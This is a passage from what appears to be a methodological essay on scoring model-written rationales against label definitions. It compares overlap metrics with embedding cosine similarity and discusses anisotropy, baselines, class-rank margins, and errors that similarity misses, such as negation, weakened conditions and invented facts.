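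Nothing similar happens with definitions, since every rationale for a label is compared with the same sentence. If one model habitually writes in the style of the codebook and another writes plainly, the first has an advantage on every item, and a larger dataset doesn't remove it. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026), on explanations for recommendations, makes the related complaint that BLEU and ROUGE mainly reward stylistic overlap, not how useful an explanation is. An evaluator could write several paraphrases of each definition, including one that uses "hurt". This would probably help rationale A a little, but the paraphrases would still contain nothing about arms or stations.

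### DesignQA: one human explanation per question

Overlap scores do poorly when there is only one reference explanation, even a proper one. *DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models that accept images could answer questions about the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which students design and race a vehicle. For 136 of the 1,451 questions, the model had to decide whether a design complied with a rule and explain its answer. The evidence was an engineering drawing in 120 of these "compliance" questions and mostly material such as stress plots and test data in the other 16. The benchmark's developers and members of a student racing team wrote the reference explanations.

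DesignQA had only one reference explanation per question, so BLEU-4 was always near zero. Doris and colleagues therefore reported BLEU-2, which needs only matching words and bigrams, and the models averaged between 0.09 and 0.27. In the threat example, the longest match between rationale A and the reference explanation is the trigram "that they will", so rationale A has a BLEU-4 of zero and a BLEU-2 of 0.24.

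BLEU-2 was not a good guide to which model understood the drawings. These are the results for two of the models on the 120 drawing questions, where guessing would get half of the answers right:

| | Accuracy | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the whole rulebook | 0.825 | 0.175 | 0.344 | 0.777 |
| Gemini 1.0, given retrieved excerpts | 0.525 | 0.176 | 0.344 | 0.644 |

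Gemini was barely better than guessing, yet it matched GPT-4o on both BLEU and ROUGE. Doris and colleagues suspect that Gemini scored well because its explanations were short, like the human ones, while many of the other models wrote much more. They suggest collecting several human explanations per question to cover more of the possible correct explanations. Cosine similarity, computed with the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 encoder, did distinguish the two models. On the other 16 questions, however, their cosine scores were close (0.745 and 0.725), although GPT-4o got 15 right and Gemini only 7.

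*MCERF* (2026) ran newer systems on the same benchmark. Its best system on those 16 questions matched GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.94 but had a ROUGE-L of 0.28, lower than all seven systems in the original study. The overlap scores seem to have depended heavily on length and phrasing, which had little to do with accuracy. *MCERF* goes a little too far in describing the scores as running opposite to accuracy, since GPT-4o with the whole rulebook had the best accuracy in the original study and nearly the best BLEU. *MCERF* attributes the low scores to differences in structure and terminology and to correct details that the reference lacked, and it advises against using any of the three similarity scores as a main criterion.

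A definition would be a worse reference than the ones in DesignQA, which were at least about the same drawing as the model's explanation. I expect BLEU-4 to be zero for most rationales that do not copy from the definition, so it would measure little except copying.

### What overlap scores are good for

Measuring copying is still useful. Rationale B shares eleven consecutive words with the definition, so an evaluator can tell that it is mostly a restatement and give its cosine similarity less weight. The same check would find the phrase about "mobilization of crowds" that Mistral-7B copied from the codebook in Halterman and Keith's example. For this purpose, the length of the longest run of copied words is probably easier to interpret than BLEU.

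Overlap is also appropriate when the exact words matter. DesignQA has 1,192 questions that require the model to repeat a rule verbatim, and it scores the answers by the F1 of the shared words. GPT-4o averaged 0.89 with the whole rulebook and 0.19 with retrieved excerpts, which often did not include the rule. A low score here does mean the answer failed, because a paraphrase is not acceptable. A moderation team might also require every rationale for "threat" to name a target or to cite the relevant policy clause by number, and a simple word search can check for the number.

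Such checks can still miss small differences, so a required number is better checked separately. One of the rules is "The vehicle must have a minimum wheelbase of 1525 mm." If a model changed only the number, its answer would still score 0.875 under DesignQA's method, which ignores articles. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), a study of explanations generated from software projects' issue-tracking data, abandoned both overlap and embedding scores partly because they missed errors like "50MB" for "500MB".

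The other advantage of overlap is that anyone can check it. The table for rationales A and B takes a few minutes to work out by hand, and each point of the score can be traced to particular words. Strange results can't come from an encoder's training data, because overlap doesn't use an encoder. Two evaluators with the same texts and settings will get the same number, provided they state which package they used and whether they applied stemming.

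### Why the two scales cannot be compared

Evaluators who report an overlap score next to a cosine similarity will nearly always find that the cosine is higher. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, provide a large example. They had seven language models read what managers said in answer to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls, and score each text on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk. Each model also wrote a justification of one to three sentences. Boustanifar and Mansouri then compared the models' justifications for the same text and measure with each other, using both the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings and the Jaccard similarity. The Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together:

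$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Mean cosine similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 across measures, and mean Jaccard similarity from 0.15 to 0.31. Over all measures, the means were 0.62 and 0.18. These scores compare two rationales rather than a rationale and a definition, but interpreting the two numbers together poses the same problem.

A Jaccard similarity of 0.18 means that 18% of the distinct words in the two texts combined appear in both. A cosine of 0.62 can't be read as a percentage, because its scale depends on the encoder. Neither score is a percentage of agreement, so they don't show that the models agreed fairly well in meaning while choosing different words.

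Word overlap and embedding similarity can also rank the same sentence pairs in opposite orders, so rescaling one score cannot reproduce the other. "The weather is lovely today" has a Jaccard similarity of 0 with "It's so sunny outside!" and 0.11 with "He drove to the stadium", because the second pair shares the word "the". The cosine similarities from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 were 0.666 for the first pair and 0.105 for the second.

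Even two overlap scores on the same texts can have different scales. Rationale B has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.71 with the definition but a Jaccard similarity of 0.56, because Jaccard ignores repeated words and divides by a larger total.

What an evaluator can compare is how unusual each value is within its own distribution. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's data, the standard deviation was 0.10 for the cosine and 0.06 for the Jaccard similarity. A cosine of 0.72 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.24 were therefore about equally far above average. (Each value in these distributions is an average over all pairs of models, so single pairs would vary more.)

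Using an overlap score alongside cosine similarity can still be informative, because they tend to fail on different texts. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) reports ROUGE-L, Jaccard and cosine similarity together, and notes that the first two penalise valid paraphrases while cosine similarity can miss contradictions. If a rationale has an unusually high cosine similarity with the definition but ordinary overlap, it probably expresses related content in its own words. If both scores are unusually high, copying is the more likely explanation, and the cosine similarity adds little evidence that the model applied the definition to the post.

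## What a given similarity value means

To interpret a cosine similarity of 0.7 between a rationale and a definition, an evaluator has to know what values the same encoder gives for unrelated texts. With the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 0.7 would be fairly high, a little above the 0.666 for the two sentences about fine weather. With vectors from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it would be remarkably low. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured an average cosine of 0.996 between random pairs of sentences in GPT-2's vector space.

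### How a shared direction inflates cosines

The cosine depends on the angle between two vectors, so adding the same vector to both can change it. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3,3) to both gives (4,3) and (3,4), whose cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The difference between the two vectors is unchanged, but both now point mostly in the direction of (3,3).

Many encoders produce vectors like this, crowded into a narrow part of the space, a property called anisotropy. The simplest fix is centring, which means subtracting the average vector of a large collection of texts from every embedding before taking the cosine. Suppose the collection is (4,3), (3,4), (2,3) and (3,2). The mean is (3,3), and subtracting it gives (1,0), (0,1), (-1,0) and (0,-1), so the first two vectors have a cosine of 0 again. The collection needs to be varied, because if it contained only (4,3) and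 (3,4), the mean would be (3.5,3.5) and the centred vectors would have a cosine of -1. *CASE* (2025), a paper on measuring sentence similarity under a stated condition, similarly reports that subtracting a single vector from real embeddings makes them more spread out.

A direction shared by all the vectors can also make a less similar pair score higher than a more similar one. Adding (3,3) to the opposite vectors (1,0) and (-1,0) gives (4,3) and (2,3), whose cosine is 0.943. Adding it to (-1,0) and (0,-1), which are at right angles, gives (2,3) and (3,2), whose cosine is only 0.923. Centring the vectors corrects the order, but rescaling the scores does not, because it leaves their order unchanged.

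Parupudi tested nineteen encoders on seven datasets of sentence pairs. In nine of the encoders, a few directions held much of the variation between texts. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with 41% of the variance in one of its 768 coordinates. Removing the ten strongest directions from these nine encoders raised the average rank correlation between cosine similarities and the datasets' labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions made little difference. In the other ten encoders, where variation was spread more evenly, removing the strongest directions lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions carried useful information.

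Nearly all the encoders trained for similarity, including all-MiniLM-L6, were among the ten with well-spread vectors, so an evaluator who uses one of them probably should not remove anything. The exception was E5-Mistral, whose vectors are crowded even though it was trained on cosine similarity. Measuring the spread is safer than inferring it from the training method.

### The same value from different encoders

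An encoder can order pairs by similarity well even when its cosine values are misleading. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 was 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs that high.

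The encoder that ordered the pairs best, e5-base, gave 82.6% of them a cosine of at least 0.8. Tacheny attributes this to its training, which set the constant $\tau$ in the contrastive loss to 0.01. At that value, if the right partner's cosine is 0.1 higher than a wrong partner's, its term in the loss is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as large. Training can therefore succeed even if all the cosines stay within a narrow range.

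Tacheny tries to correct this by fitting an increasing function for each encoder that converts its cosines into human ratings. Before this calibration, people gave a rating of at least 0.8 to between 29% and 73% of the pairs that scored above 0.8, depending on the encoder. After calibration, the range was 79% to 86%. On two other datasets, whose annotators had followed different instructions, the calibrated scores were generally lower than the human ratings.

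Calibrating definition similarity would require people to rate how well rationales fit definitions, because a function fitted to ratings of ordinary sentence pairs would give numbers on the wrong scale. Calibration preserves the encoder's ranking of rationales, so a bad rationale that scores above a good one will still do so afterwards.

The scale may vary even within one encoder. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosines between BERT's word vectors understate the similarity of common words. The researchers took pairs of sentences containing the same word and classified the word as having the same meaning in both if the cosine passed a threshold. For the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% passed the threshold. This result is about single words, so it applies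 most directly to BERTScore. If something similar happens with whole texts, a definition in everyday language could have a different typical score from one full of technical terms.

### When cosines are arbitrary

Some models have a more basic problem than scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that the cosine similarities between embeddings are not unique in one kind of linear recommender system. A table $X$ records which users chose which items, and training looks for matrices $A$ and $B$ such that $XAB^\top$ is close to $X$. Each row of $XA$ is a user's embedding and each row of $B$ is an item's, and the dot product of the two predicts the user's interest in the item.

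Training also includes a penalty on large values (regularisation), which commonly takes one of two forms:

$$\text{joint: }\ \lambda\,\|AB^\top\|_F^2 \qquad\qquad \text{separate: }\ \lambda\left(\|XA\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\right)$$

The joint penalty depends only on the product $AB^\top$. Multiplying a column of $B$ by 3 and dividing the matching column of $A$ by 3 leaves that product unchanged, so the predictions and the penalty stay the same. Both versions therefore meet the training objective equally well, but the cosines between items differ.

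A small invented example shows the effect. Two items have the embeddings (1,1) and (1,-1), and a user has (2,1).

- The items have a cosine of 0, and the user's predicted interest in them is 3 and 1.
- After the rescaling, the items are (3,1) and (3,-1) and the user is (2/3,1).
- The predicted interest is still 3 and 1, but the items' cosine is now 8/10, or 0.8.

Steck and colleagues show that if the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, the pattern of cosines varied greatly between permitted rescalings. The separate penalty permits only rotations, which do not affect cosines. They say it is an open question whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity.

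The proof does not apply to encoders trained on cosine similarity. Stretching one dimension of such an encoder's output would change the cosines and therefore the loss, so training favours some scalings over others. Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine similarity as a remedy. They expect similar problems in deep models, because these combine several kinds of regularisation, but they do not prove it. Their result is a good reason to distrust cosines between vectors that were not trained for cosine comparison, such as the internal states of an ordinary language model. It is a much weaker objection to all-MiniLM-L6-v2, where the main difficulty is that the loss does not determine the overall level of the scores.

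### What unrelated explanations score

An evaluator can measure that level with a random-pair baseline, the average score of rationales paired with texts they do not belong to. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *ProBel*, report a version of it for explanations of why a text is or is not propaganda. Their dataset contains Arabic and English news sentences and social media posts, and GPT-o1 wrote a reference explanation for each from the correct labels. They scored models' explanations against these references with BERTScore:

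| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Two random reference explanations | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Model without examples (zero-shot) | 0.381 | 0.657 |
| Model with five examples in the prompt | 0.626 | 0.672 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.663 | 0.718 |

The English zero-shot model scored only 0.03 above its baseline, while the fine-tuned models scored about 0.09 above theirs in both languages. Without the baselines in the first row, readers would miss this difference, because the English zero-shot model's score (0.657) is close to the Arabic fine-tuned model's (0.663). The baselines differ because BERTScore used a different encoder for each language.

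The Arabic zero-shot model scored far below its baseline because it answered every Arabic item in English. We can therefore infer almost nothing from its score about the quality of its reasoning.

The *ProBel* baseline may be slightly too strict for the zero-shot models. It compares references with each other, and GPT-o1 wrote them all, so even unrelated references probably share a style. The fine-tuned models learned that style from the training data, which may account for some of their 0.09. A fairer baseline would compare each model's explanations with the references for other items, because the model's style would then affect both scores equally.

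The drug-safety study *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* provides a baseline for cosine similarity. Experts and GPT-5.2 answered the same nine questions about each report of a possible side effect and explained their answers. Explanations for unrelated questions, such as whether the reaction came after the drug and whether objective evidence confirmed it, had cosine similarities of about 0.30 to 0.40. The average between the model's explanation and an expert's for the same question was 0.563, only about 0.16 to 0.26 higher. It therefore indicates less agreement than it would if unrelated explanations scored 0.

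The study concludes from similarities of 0.30 to 0.40 that its embeddings are nearly isotropic (evenly spread) and need no correction. This seems generous, because if vectors with several hundred dimensions were evenly spread, unrelated texts would nearly always have cosines within about 0.1 of zero. However, all the reasoning in the study is about drug side effects, so some of the similarity may be genuine. For interpreting the scores, the cause matters less than the fact that an irrelevant explanation gets about 0.35.

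The same study found that for seven of the nine questions, experts gave nearly identical reasoning in almost every case, because the reports rarely contained the information needed. For those questions, cosine similarity measures how close the model's text is to a fixed template. Similarity to a label definition always has this limitation.

### How averaging hides variation

Averaging many embeddings before comparing them can push the cosine close to 1. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) asked 303 people whether they would break a policy in ten scenarios, and why. In one, a friend wants flour but has said not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour costs $10.01. DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned language models on people's answers and explanations. For each scenario, they averaged the embeddings of the people's explanations into one vector, a centroid,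 and did the same for the models' explanations. After fine-tuning, the cosine between the two centroids was between 0.99 and 1 in every scenario.

The models' decisions matched people's much less closely. After fine-tuning on explanations, GPT-4o's refusal rate still differed from the human rate by an average of 15.9 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 21.9 points.

The centroids of two sets of explanations can match even when no individual explanations do. Suppose half the people buy the flour because a cent is trivial, with the vector (1,0), and half refuse because their friend set a limit, with the vector (0,1). If a model always gives the same undecided explanation, with the vector (1,1), the cosine between its centroid and the people's centroid is 1, but its cosine with each person's explanation is 0.707. Comparing the centroid of 900 rationales for "threat" with the definition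 would hide the rationales that are about something else. Scoring each rationale separately and reporting the spread would show them.

### Comparing with every definition

The best way to make similarity values interpretable is to compare each rationale with every label's definition, not just the assigned label's. The evaluator can then report the assigned label's rank by similarity and the *margin*, which is the similarity to the assigned label's definition minus the highest similarity to any other label's definition.

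In the earlier toy case, the rationale was (2,1,2) and its label's definition (1,2,2). Two other labels now have the definitions (2,-1,2) and (2,-2,1).

| Definition | Dot product with the rationale | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned label, (1,2,2) | 8 | 0.889 |
| Rival, (2,-1,2) | 7 | 0.778 |
| Third label, (2,-2,1) | 4 | 0.444 |

The assigned label ranks first of three, with a score of 0.889. The next highest score is 0.778, so the margin is 0.111. The two wrong definitions average 0.611, which puts the assigned label's score 0.278 above the baseline for this rationale, though a real baseline would average over many rationales. The margin is smaller because it depends only on the higher-scoring wrong definition, so a score can be far above the baseline even when a similar category fits almost as well.

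A shared direction raises the cosines by different amounts and brings them closer together, which shrinks the margin. If we add (3,3,3) to the vectors for the rationale and all the definitions, the two highest cosines become 0.985 and 0.972. The assigned label still ranks first, but the margin falls from 0.111 to 0.013. Margins from different encoders are therefore no more comparable than cosines. Dividing each margin by the standard deviation of the random-pair scores makes the comparison fairer.

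Ranks are easier to compare across encoders, but they depend on the number of labels. In Halterman and Keith's smallest codebook, which has 8 classes, the assigned label would rank first about one time in eight even if the rationale were unrelated to any of them. In the largest, which has 142, it would rank first less than 1% of the time. Margins also tend to shrink as labels are added, because another label is more likely to score close to the assigned one. If two labels mean nearly the same thing, even a good rationale may get only a small margin or a rank of 2.

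Some definitions might score high with almost any rationale, perhaps because they are broad. Suppose a rationale for "threat" has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the definition of threat and 0.72 with that of harassment, so "threat" ranks second. If rationales for other labels average 0.50 with the threat definition and 0.65 with the harassment definition, this rationale is 0.20 above the threat baseline but only 0.07 above the harassment baseline. Comparing each score with the baseline for its definition therefore shows that "threat" is the better match.

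Choosing the definition nearest to a rationale is a way of classifying the rationale. A rank of 1 means that this classifier, using only the rationale, assigned the same label as the model. The rank therefore tests whether the label and rationale are consistent. This test would probably catch the antenna explanation for a digital-communication patent, but it would not catch a model that misread a patent and then wrote a rationale to suit its wrong label. If the correct labels are available, the evaluator can also check how often the nearest definition is the correct one and which labels the classifier confuses.

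### Class similarity and class rank

The idea of scoring an explanation against every class goes back at least to *Generating Visual Explanations* by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016). Their system wrote a sentence explaining why a photograph showed a particular species of bird. The dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and people had written five sentences about each photograph. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished explanations from descriptions, which depend only on the image, and from definitions, which depend only on the class. A good explanation mentions features typical of the species and visible in the photograph.

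They measured similarity with CIDEr, an overlap score that gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in the dataset, so mentioning "red eyes" counts for more than mentioning a black wing. They measured relevance to the image by comparing each generated sentence with people's sentences about the same photograph, and *class similarity* by comparing it with all the sentences about that species. A model that writes better sentences could score higher on class similarity without being any more specific to the species, so they added *class rank*. They scored each sentence against all 200 species and recorded the rank of the correct species.

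The comparison included the full system and four simpler versions. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five versions' sentences for 91 photographs by how well the sentences explained the classification. Lower is better for both kinds of rank.

| What the model used | Image relevance (CIDEr) | Class similarity | Class rank (1–200) | Experts' rank (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only ("definition") | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
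| Image only ("description") | 42.0 | 35.3 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Image and class | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image, with training to be class-specific | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Image and class, with that training (full system) | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full system did best on every measure. Its average class rank of 13.12 is far better than the 100 or so expected by chance, but some other species usually still matched better than the correct one. This is partly because many true descriptions of a bird, such as "a white bird with grey wings", fit several species. When Hendricks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the species from sentences written by people, it was right only 22% of the time.

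The image-only model with class-specific training came second on class similarity but fourth on class rank, and the experts put it last. The experts' top three were also the top three on class rank, in the same order. This is only mild support for preferring rank to raw similarity, because there were just two experts and the differences between the models were small.

The class-specific training rewarded the model when the classifier could identify the species from its sentence. The classifier identified the species from 59% of the full system's sentences, compared with 22% of the plain image-only model's. Hendricks and colleagues did not use this accuracy to measure class relevance, because some of the models had trained on it directly. The same objection would apply to an evaluator who uses the margin to select or train a model and then reports the margin as evidence that the rationales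 are good.

The class-only model is the most instructive for definition similarity. It didn't use the photograph, so it produced the same sentence for every photograph of a species. Yet it came second on class rank and with the experts, and it even beat the plain image-only model on relevance to the image. But its sentence for the downy woodpecker always mentioned a red spot on the head, including for a bird that had none. A rationale that only restates the label's definition could do well on margin and rank in the same way.

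Evaluators can run a similar check on text by giving a language model only the label and its definition, asking it for a plausible rationale, and scoring the result against every definition. If the real rationales have no better margins or ranks than the label-only rationales, the scores provide no evidence that the real ones were based on the texts they were supposed to explain.

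## Errors in a rationale that similarity does not detect

A rationale can match its label's definition very closely and still be wrong about the post. In the running example, the post is "If I see you at the station tomorrow, I will break your arm", and the definition of a threat is "A statement that expresses intent to cause physical harm to a specific person or group". The table lists a correct rationale, A, and five faulty ones, with each rationale's word overlap with the definition.

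| Error | Rationale | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (rationale A) | The writer warns that they will hurt the person they are addressing. | 0.15 |
| Negation (rationale B) | The post does not express intent to cause physical harm to a specific person or group. | 0.71 |
| Weakened condition | The writer expresses a wish to cause physical harm to a specific person. | 0.71 |
| Neighbouring category | The writer encourages others to cause physical harm to a specific person. | 0.59 |
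| Copied definition | The post expresses intent to cause physical harm to a specific person or group. | 0.83 |
| Invented fact | The writer warns that they will shoot the person they are addressing. | 0.15 |

None of the faulty rationales scores below A. Most reuse the definition's words, and the one with the invented fact ties with A because neither "hurt" nor "shoot" is in the definition. Cosine similarity depends less on word overlap, but it has related weaknesses, several of which researchers have measured.

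### Negation

A negated sentence has the same topic and nearly the same words as the original, and most of an encoder's training rewards matching topics. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives an example with nine encoders. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. The encoders gave this pair cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.93 to 0.97. Eight encoders scored the negation as closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

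The polar bear example is harder than average. Cao also took many pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent and checked whether each encoder placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the negated version. Eight general-purpose encoders were right 77% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. On a harder test, which combines negation with antonyms and offers three candidates, the average was 59%, where chance is 33%. The best encoder, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, reached 82%.

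Cao's remedy reweights the embedding without retraining the encoder. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so Cao could measure how much each dimension contributes to the paraphrase's lead over the negation. If $\bar v_k$ is the average contribution of dimension $k$, scaled so that the largest is 1, the weight of that dimension is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}}$$

where a larger $a$ favours the dimensions that respond to negation. With weights learned from 200 examples of the harder test, average accuracy on it rose from 59% to 74%. Weights learned from simple negation added only about two points, so an evaluator would need examples that resemble the errors of interest.

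Other researchers change the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes further training on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Such training can make an encoder worse at general search, as the title of *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) indicates, but this may not matter to an evaluator who only compares rationales with definitions. In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) instead reserved parts of the embedding for particular aspects of meaning. They assigned 16 of the 384 numbers to negation, so an evaluator can compare two texts on negation alone.

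Part of the apparent failure to detect negation comes from how people write test pairs. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) points out that people usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing nearly everything. In its examples, reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful rewrites. A test that compares the two kinds of pair therefore mixes a difference in meaning with a much larger difference in wording.

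Frias separated the effects of wording and meaning with four variants of each original sentence. Two were faithful rewrites and two were reversals, and one of each kept most of the original words while the other kept few. He measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random faithful rewrite scores higher than a random reversal, where 0.5 is chance. Across nine encoder configurations and two tasks, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations when he compared reversals that kept most of the words with faithful rewrites that kept few. With word overlap held constant, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best configurations reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling full reversals from paraphrases with the same high overlap. Strong encoders therefore do detect negation, but a large difference in wording can hide it.

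Comparing A with B has the same flaw as the naive test, because A paraphrases the definition and B copies it. A fairer test of an encoder compares B with the table's copied definition, which uses almost the same words as B but gives the opposite verdict. An encoder could pass that test and still not score A above B. In Frias's data, the best cut-off for separating faithful from reversed texts differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between the high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, so no single cut-off suited both.

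The problem tends to get worse with length. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. The sentence has a cosine of 0.96 with a harmlessly edited version ("may very well be" for "may be") and 0.98 with a negated version.

### Dropped and weakened conditions

The post "I hope somebody breaks your arm" expresses a wish, but the example definition requires intent. If a model labels the post a threat, the "weakened condition" rationale in the table describes the post accurately but does not justify the label. Dropping a condition can be just as serious. For example, a model might label "I will tell your boss what you did" a threat, with the rationale that the writer expresses intent to cause harm to a specific person. The definition requires physical harm, so the post does not meet it, yet adding the missing word "physical" to the rationale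 would only raise the ROUGE-1 F1 from 0.69 to 0.74.

Frias found that embeddings handle weakened conditions even worse than negation. He examined a working safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine is below 0.60. It raised no alarms for 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and their lowest cosine was 0.83. One rewrite, which changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug...", had a cosine of 0.96. The check also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites.

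The table gives the AUROC for each type of edit on the two sets of texts. Values below 0.5 mean the broken instructions tended to score higher than the faithful rewrites.

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Condition deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |

In the first set, every instruction with a weakened "must" scored higher than every faithful rewrite. The sets are small, a single annotator labelled them, and the texts are short instructions about software and medicine, so the exact figures may not hold for rationales. But the ordering makes sense because "should" and "must" occur in much the same sentences, which gives an encoder little basis for separating them.

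Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, also found that some changes are harder to detect than negation. They edited English sentences and checked whether encoders put the original or the edited version closer to a translation of the original, in more than 275 languages. Encoders did best on negation and worse when the edit swapped who did what to whom, used an antonym, or replaced a word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird". Using a more general word resembles loosening a condition, and the swap would turn a rationale about a writer who threatens a reader into one about a reader who threatens a writer. Accuracy was also 15–16% lower for paragraphs with one changed sentence than for single sentences, and a long rationale with one wrong sentence poses the same difficulty.

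### Neighbouring categories

Suppose the moderation scheme also has a label for incitement, defined as "A statement that encourages others to cause physical harm to a specific person or group". This definition shares 13 of its 15 words with the definition of a threat. The "neighbouring category" rationale in the table describes incitement, but its ROUGE-1 F1 with the definition of a threat is 0.59, far above rationale A's.

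Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, use a simple formula to explain why cosines have trouble with such cases. Imagine that an embedding splits neatly into a part $c$ for the concept of interest and a part $z$ for everything else, such as topic and style. The cosine of two texts is then

$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j+z_i\cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\|c_i\|^2+\|z_i\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_j\|^2+\|z_j\|^2}}$$

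If the topic component $z$ is much longer than the concept component $c$, the topic dominates the cosine similarity. For example, let the definition be (1,3), where the 1 stands for the concept and the 3 for the topic of violence. A rationale with the same topic but the opposite concept is (-1,3), and its cosine similarity to the definition is still (-1+9)/10, or 0.8. Real embeddings do not separate concept from topic this neatly, which makes the problem harder.

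The margin helps here because the faulty rationale's ROUGE-1 F1 with the definition of incitement is 0.74, so "threat" would not rank first. A good encoder should rank the two definitions in the same order. But the margin only works if the scheme defines the neighbouring category. If it has no label for incitement, "threat" may well be the closest definition available.

Li and colleagues also suggest having a language model rewrite the text to remove the concept but keep the topic, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's as a baseline. In the toy case, a neutral rationale is (0,3) and has a cosine of 0.95 with the definition. A rationale with the right concept scores 1, which is 0.05 above the baseline, and one with the opposite concept scores 0.15 below it. The method needs an extra language-model call for each rationale, and the result depends on the rewrite removing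 the concept and nothing else.

### Copied definitions and invented facts

Better encoders could reduce the errors above, but they cannot solve the last two, because definition similarity compares only the rationale and the definition. If a model gives the same rationale for two different posts, both get the same score.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, describe what is missing. They treat an explanation $E$ as a message that carries information about two things, the input $X$ and the label $Y$:

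$$\text{relevance}=I(X;E)=H(E)-H(E\mid X),\qquad \text{informativeness}=I(Y;E)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid E)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Relevance is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the explanation, and informativeness is how much knowing the explanation reduces uncertainty about the label. Definition similarity is related to informativeness, since a rationale that is clearly closest to one definition indicates the label, but it does not measure anything comparable to relevance.

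Zhu and Rudzicz estimated relevance by training a small model to match inputs with explanations in a batch. The estimate is $\log N$ minus the model's average loss, where $N$ is the batch size. If a batch of 100 different threatening posts all have the copied definition as their rationale, the model can match them no better than chance, so its loss is $\log 100$ and the relevance is zero. If every rationale mentioned unique details of its post, the estimate could approach $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The copied rationales are like the class-only captions in Hendricks and colleagues' bird study, which were identical for every photograph of a species.

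Zhu and Rudzicz tested both measures, relevance and informativeness, on sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. ChatGPT received each pair with its label and wrote an explanation. For two of the three embedding models, simple comparisons of the input and explanation (shared words, edit distance and cosine) accounted for 57% and 60% of the variation in relevance. An evaluator could therefore use the similarity between rationale and post as an easily computed substitute for relevance. The informativeness estimates are harder to trust. With OpenAI's embedding, they averaged about zero although ChatGPT had seen the labels, so the method probably failed to extract information that was in the explanations.

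Relevance would help to expose copied definitions, but it is a weak check for invented facts. The rationale "The writer warns that they will shoot the person they are addressing" fits this post better than it fits most others, so a matching model would probably pair them correctly. Finding the error requires comparing the claim about shooting with the text of the post.

### Entailment models

An entailment model predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Unlike a sentence encoder, it processes both texts together, and its training examples include contradictory pairs that share most of their words.

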